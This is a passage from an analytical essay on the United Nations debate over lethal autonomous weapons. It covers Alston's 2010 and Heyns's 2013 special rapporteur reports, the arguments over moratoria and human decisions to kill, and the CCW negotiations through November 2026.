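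The four injured people would also be a problem, because the law forbids shooting at people who are too badly wounded to fight. Human Rights Watch doubted that a robot sentry could tell whether someone it had shot was seriously hurt, slightly hurt or faking, and thought it might shoot them again unnecessarily.

### War at less risk to one's own side

The third argument applies even if robots identify every target correctly. Leaders hesitate to start wars partly because their own soldiers will die and wars are expensive. Robots could reduce both the deaths and the expense, so Alston argued that leaders might choose war more easily and more often break the law that limits when states may use force. He thought this especially likely when the other side had no comparable technology.

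Heyns added that fewer deaths in each war would not guarantee fewer deaths overall. If robots halved the deaths in an average war but made wars three times as common, total deaths would rise by half. He also doubted the usual comparison between sending robots and sending troops, because when the public would not support a ground invasion, the alternative to robots may be to use no force at all.

According to Heyns's summary, the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman objected that the same reasoning would count against drones and high-altitude airstrikes with smart bombs, which also protect the side that uses them and so weaken a political restraint on war. Taken far enough, the argument would imply that states should not develop anything that makes war less deadly, seemingly including body armour.

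Heyns replied that removing a soldier's risk differs in kind from reducing it. He wrote that when one side faces no danger and its only cost is money, it is doubtful whether the conflict is still war rather than one-sided killing. This answers the point about body armour but not the one about drones, whose pilots are already out of danger. Heyns conceded that the problem was present with drones and said that autonomous weapons would take it to an extreme. He also warned that an enemy with no soldiers to shoot at might attack the other state's civilians instead, which is a reason to doubt that such a war would be free of risk.

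Whether safer weapons lead to more wars is an empirical question. Human Rights Watch points to American drone operations in countries including Pakistan and Yemen, and cites Singer and other military experts who believe that drones have already made it easier for leaders to use force. These examples fit the argument, but they don't show what the United States would have done without drones. It might have done nothing or sent piloted aircraft. Alston also warned that robots might alienate the population in a counter-insurgency, which would make it harder to end a war that robots had made easier to start.

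Alston feared a similar effect on individual operators, who might kill more readily from a safe distance with a "Playstation mentality". Sharkey's *Killing Made Easy* (2012) places robots at the end of a long line of weapons, from stones and bows to bombers, that let people kill from increasing distances. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that some drone operators compared strikes to a video game because they felt emotionally detached. This gives Alston some support, but it concerns how operators feel, whereas he worried that they might shoot when they should not. To test this, researchers would have to compare the decisions of remote operators with those of soldiers on the spot who had the same information.

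Distance could also make operators more careful. A soldier who might die in the next few seconds has a strong reason to shoot first, while an operator far from the battlefield can wait. A drone's cameras may also show the target in more detail than a pilot flying overhead would see. The "Playstation" worry is about people who fire by remote control, since a fully automated weapon would have no operator to become detached.

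## The proposed expert group and Heyns's 2013 report

Alston wanted experts to work on these problems before armies settled them in practice. In paragraph 48 of his report, he asked the Secretary-General to bring together military and civilian representatives of states, authorities on human rights and humanitarian law, philosophers and ethicists, and scientists and developers. They would advise on measures and guidelines to help robotic weapons comply with the law. Alston thought most human rights specialists could not understand the technology, so he needed the engineers and officers, even though some of them would have a vested interest in the weapons.

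Alston wanted the group to consider, at a minimum, a rule that a robotic weapon must be at least as safe as a comparable manned one, requirements for testing before deployment, and recording equipment that would let investigators find out what happened in an alleged wrongful attack.

The safety rule may be less demanding than it sounds. Safety standards for a machine gun mostly cover the gun itself, such as whether it overheats or fires by accident. Armies rely on training and military courts to govern a soldier's judgement about whom to shoot. If a robot replaced the soldier, it could meet every standard for the old gun without anyone checking how well it chose targets. To prevent this, the group would have had to compare the robot with the gun and the soldier together, and Alston had already said that nobody knew what criteria to use.

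In paragraph 49 he added that the group could also work on common definitions, the need for empirical studies, and "the fundamental question" of whether lethal force should ever be fully automated. Oddly, he wrote that the group "should" consider safety, testing and recording, but only that it "could" address the question he called fundamental. He asked for neither a ban nor a moratorium and set no deadline. In all three of his main topics, he took it for granted that states would go on building these weapons.

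### The presentation in October 2010

Alston had left office by the autumn, so Heyns presented the report on 22 October 2010 to the General Assembly's Third Committee, which handles human rights. It was his first appearance there as Special Rapporteur. According to the United Nations' *Past Trends towards Increasing 'Criminalization' of Irregular Migration Continue*, a press release on the day's meetings, he spoke about information technology, then targeted killings, and then robots. He repeated Alston's proposal and particularly emphasized the question of full automation.

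Representatives of Pakistan, Switzerland, Cuba, the European Union, Canada, the United States and Liechtenstein spoke in the discussion. The press release reports only one exchange about robots. The Swiss representative suggested that people could create robotic systems more ethical than humans, a view close to Arkin's. Heyns replied that the idea could start a lengthy debate, that such systems would leave out human compassion, and that experts needed to meet to discuss it. He said that an automatic decision to pull the trigger "raises some red lights".

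The subject of robots was easy to miss that day. The UN's press officers wrote their headline about migrants, and their opening summary of Heyns's speech mentions only the proposed group on information technology. Heyns did not list robots among his possible subjects for future research, which included children's right to life and organised crime.

Reuters gave the robots more prominence but described the call for a panel as "an apparent reference to U.S. drones". A fuller version of the story, Gulf News' *UN asked to study use of drones*, attributes to Heyns two statements from paragraphs 18 and 20 of Alston's report. The mistake was small, since Heyns was presenting the report and may have read the words aloud.

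The reference to drones was more misleading, though understandable. Alston had criticised American drone strikes in the same document, and Heyns had just talked about targeted killings. But people chose those drones' targets, and much of what Alston wanted the group to examine concerned machines that would depend less on people. Readers of the story could easily have mistaken the panel for an inquiry into the CIA, which would not have helped if the group was to include American officers.

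### What happened to the group

On 28 October, six days after the presentation, more than forty states submitted a draft resolution, *Extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2010). They took up Alston's proposal for a group on information technology but not his proposal for one on robots. The UN General Assembly adopted the final text on 21 December as resolution 65/208, published as *Extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2011). It does not mention robotic weapons either, and it only takes note of Alston's report, whereas the draft had taken note of it "with appreciation".

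States weakened even the proposal they kept. The draft encouraged the High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a consultation on information technology, but the final version only encouraged the High Commissioner's office to consider convening one, within existing resources.

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 122 votes to one, with 62 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The recorded dispute was about whether to name people killed because of their sexual orientation. The same dispute had arisen when the Third Committee approved the text on 16 November, a vote covered in the United Nations' *General Assembly Will Hold 'World Conference on Indigenous Peoples' in 2014* (2010). The sponsors had dropped the robotics group before the negotiations began, and there is no sign that governments debated and rejected it.

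The following year the Human Rights Council, in its *Mandate of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, took note of the office's earlier recommendations and invited states to consider them, but this was too general to revive the proposal. The Secretary-General's group almost certainly never met, since Heyns made the proposal again in 2013 without mentioning any meeting, and he would have had good reason to cite one.

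Alston's analysis had more success outside the UN's committees. He reworked it into an article for the *Journal of Law, Information and Science*, and Human Rights Watch quoted him at the opening of *Losing Humanity* in 2012.

### What Heyns changed

In paragraph 35 of his 2013 report, Heyns wrote that it "repeats and strengthens" Alston's proposal, but he also changed the proposal considerably.

| | Alston, 2010 | Heyns, 2013 |
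|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Armed robots of all kinds, including remote-controlled ones | Lethal autonomous robotics (LARs) only |
| Pause | None | National moratoria until states agree on a framework |
| Who convenes the experts | The Secretary-General | The High Commissioner for Human Rights |
| Deadline | None | A published report within a year |
| Burden of proof | Not assigned | On those who want to deploy the weapons |
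| Should machines decide to kill? | A question for the group | An argument that they should not |

Heyns described Alston's report as a study of LARs, although people operated most of the weapons it discussed. He chose a narrower subject for his own report partly because he planned a separate one on armed drones for the General Assembly later that year. The narrower focus also made his proposal about autonomous weapons less likely to be mistaken for a complaint about the CIA.

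The moratoria were the largest addition. Heyns wanted the Human Rights Council to call on every state to stop at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of LARs. Article 36, a British weapons organisation, summarised this as a moratorium on development, but Heyns's list left out research and development. He noted elsewhere that governments are reluctant to regulate research because free scientific study is valued, and that the same robot can defuse bombs or carry a gun. Under his minimum terms, a laboratory could have continued to write targeting software as long as it did not test a weapon that used it.

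Governments able to build LARs had said that they did not plan to use them. Heyns did not find this reassuring, because states had at first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance and later armed them. Drawing on David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, he also argued that before a technology exists, people know too little about its risks to regulate it well, but once it exists, the companies and armies that depend on it may be too powerful to control. Heyns thought 2013 might be the best chance states would ever have to regulate LARs.

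A moratorium would keep vested interests from growing, but it could also slow down learning about the weapons. Alston had wanted more testing, whereas Heyns wanted it to stop. Heyns's panel needed some information that only tests could provide, though computer simulations might have partly made up for the lack of them.

Read literally, Heyns's definition of LARs covered Harpy, so a government that adopted the moratorium would have had to retire weapons like it or explain why they were not LARs.

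Heyns saw a precedent in a US Department of Defense directive issued in November 2012. It required that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force", and it banned the development and fielding of LARs unless officials followed certain approval procedures. Heyns called this a form of moratorium. That was generous, because a rule that lets officials approve a weapon is closer to a licence system than a pause. Still, the directive showed that a major military power would accept some restraint before it had the weapons.

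Heyns also changed the burden of proof, which was less conspicuous but probably just as important. Alston had treated uncertainty about whether a robot could obey the law as a reason for study, while Heyns treated it as a reason to keep the robot out of use. Anyone who wanted to deploy a LAR would have to show that a specific use was acceptable in particular circumstances, and Heyns wrote that "considerable proof will be required".

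Heyns did not say who would judge the proof. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must already check whether a new weapon would be unlawful, but they do this themselves and need not publish the result. A government that wanted a LAR might therefore judge its own proof. Heyns asked governments to disclose at least how they conduct these reviews and how they measure a robot's performance. Outsiders could then criticise a careless review, but they could not stop it.

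### Whether a machine should decide to kill

Paragraphs 89 to 97 of Heyns's report address Alston's closing question. Heyns asked readers to suppose that robots could comply with humanitarian law and would, on average, save lives. He then asked whether it would still be wrong to let them decide whom to kill. If so, he wrote, no other consideration could justify their use, however well they performed. The objection would also apply to killing enemy fighters, whom soldiers may lawfully kill.

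Heyns began with the law, citing the Hague Convention of 1907, which requires fighters "to be commanded by a person", and the Martens Clause, a longstanding rule of humanitarian law that demands respect for the principle of humanity in war. Asaro had inferred that humanitarian law implicitly requires a human to make the decision to use lethal force. On this view, a machine's decision to kill is inherently arbitrary, so every resulting death violates the right to life.

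Those texts give limited support to this argument. The words in the Hague rules come from a list of conditions that militias must meet to count as lawful fighters, and a robot in a unit with a human commander could arguably satisfy them. Asaro's conclusion also depends on what "arbitrary" means. If a killing is arbitrary when nobody had a lawful reason for it, a machine that follows lawful human instructions need not kill arbitrarily.

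Heyns's moral argument is more persuasive. He wrote that a person somewhere has to decide to use lethal force and "internalize" the cost of each life lost. People let machines call the lines in tennis but not try criminal cases, and many legal systems are reluctant even to try absent defendants. Robots assist in surgery and rescue work without deciding that someone should die. He wrote that "machines lack morality and mortality" and should not have power over human life and death. He also appealed to a common intuition with Sparrow's comparison of robotic killing to the extermination of vermin.

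The main objection to this principle is that following it could lead to more deaths, and Heyns set out that objection fairly earlier in his report. Suppose that soldiers searching a town would kill ten civilians by mistake, and that thoroughly tested robots would kill four. If Heyns's principle is absolute, the army must send the soldiers and accept six more deaths. Those six people also have a right to life, and they would probably care more about surviving than about who made the decision. Jonathan Herbach, whom Heyns cited, had gone further, suggesting that armies might be obliged to use robots that complied better with the law, much as some human rights groups had argued for using smart bombs over less accurate ones.

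Heyns's partial answer was that soldiers sometimes spare people they could lawfully kill, which comparisons of this kind usually miss because they count unlawful or mistaken killings. A robot that always obeyed the law might never show this restraint. In the same town, the robots might save six civilians but kill twenty fighters whom soldiers would have let surrender or run away. This is a good reason to count all the deaths before claiming that robots save lives, but it does not help if the full count still favours the robots.

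Heyns also wrote that after two world wars, the people who had personally made the central military decisions founded the United Nations, and that nearly 70 years had passed without another global war. He took this as evidence of what happens when people have to bear responsibility for killing. This evidence is weak because nuclear weapons and American power are at least as plausible explanations for the long peace. People also made the killing decisions throughout both wars, in which tens of millions died.

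Another difficulty is that soldiers already often kill without weighing each life. An artillery crew that shells a map reference may never learn who was there. Heyns pointed out that landmines, which like autonomous weapons kill without a human decision at the time, had been banned partly for this reason, but states have not banned artillery. He could reply that an officer still chose to shell that place at that hour. But an officer who sends a robot into one valley for one hour makes a fairly similar choice, and the disagreement becomes about how much the officer must know and how long the machine may act alone.

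Heyns left the principle open in his conclusions. He wrote that LARs might comply with the law in some circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers, and that their advocates could try to prove particular uses acceptable. Such proof would be pointless if machines must never decide to kill. He seems to have believed the argument without wanting his recommendations to depend on it, and people on both sides could accept a temporary pause.

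### The talks from 2013 to 2026

Heyns presented his report to the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. According to Article 36, he warned of "mechanical slaughter" and called for a "collective pause", and 24 states took part in the discussion. In *Consensus*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations seeking a ban, listed 20. By either count, the discussion was much broader than in 2010, when there was a single exchange.

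Article 36 listed eleven states that raised serious concerns: Algeria, Argentina (for the Latin American and Caribbean group), Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Indonesia, Mexico, Morocco, Pakistan, Sierra Leone and Switzerland. All but Switzerland are in the global South, where Alston had expected much of the harm to occur. Less than three years earlier, Switzerland's representative had raised the possibility of more ethical robots.

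States welcomed the idea of further talks but did not hold them in the panel Heyns proposed. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported that by October 2013 France was consulting other governments about a mandate for talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons. Heyns spoke at a UN side event in New York on 22 October, three years to the day after he had presented Alston's report. By the end of that month, 30 states had spoken publicly on the subject since the May debate, according to the campaign's *More states speak out at UN*. India, Japan and South Africa were among the newcomers.

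The CCW talks began in Geneva in 2014, and from 2017 a formal group of governmental experts conducted them. This group differed from the one that Alston or Heyns had asked for. Governments chose the delegates and made the decisions, while philosophers, engineers and human rights lawyers could only try to persuade the governments. The talks were also narrower in scope. Alston wanted his group to consider robots in general, "especially but not limited to" those for warfare, and Heyns had warned that governments might use LARs against demonstrators. The CCW is a treaty about weapons in armed conflict, so it is poorly suited to dealing with their use by police.

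The CCW also works by consensus, so a few governments can block or dilute a decision. That happened again in November 2026. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules within a short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters story in The News International. In 2010, Alston had criticised the same three governments for targeted killings. On 21 November the conference agreed to further discussions to develop rules within two years.

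The governments did not decide whether the rules would be binding. The News International also reported that Russia's opposition had weakened the agreement and that the outcome disappointed human rights groups. The Associated Press reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), published by ABC News, that efforts to establish rules had "run aground". A diplomat from a country that supported new laws told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse.
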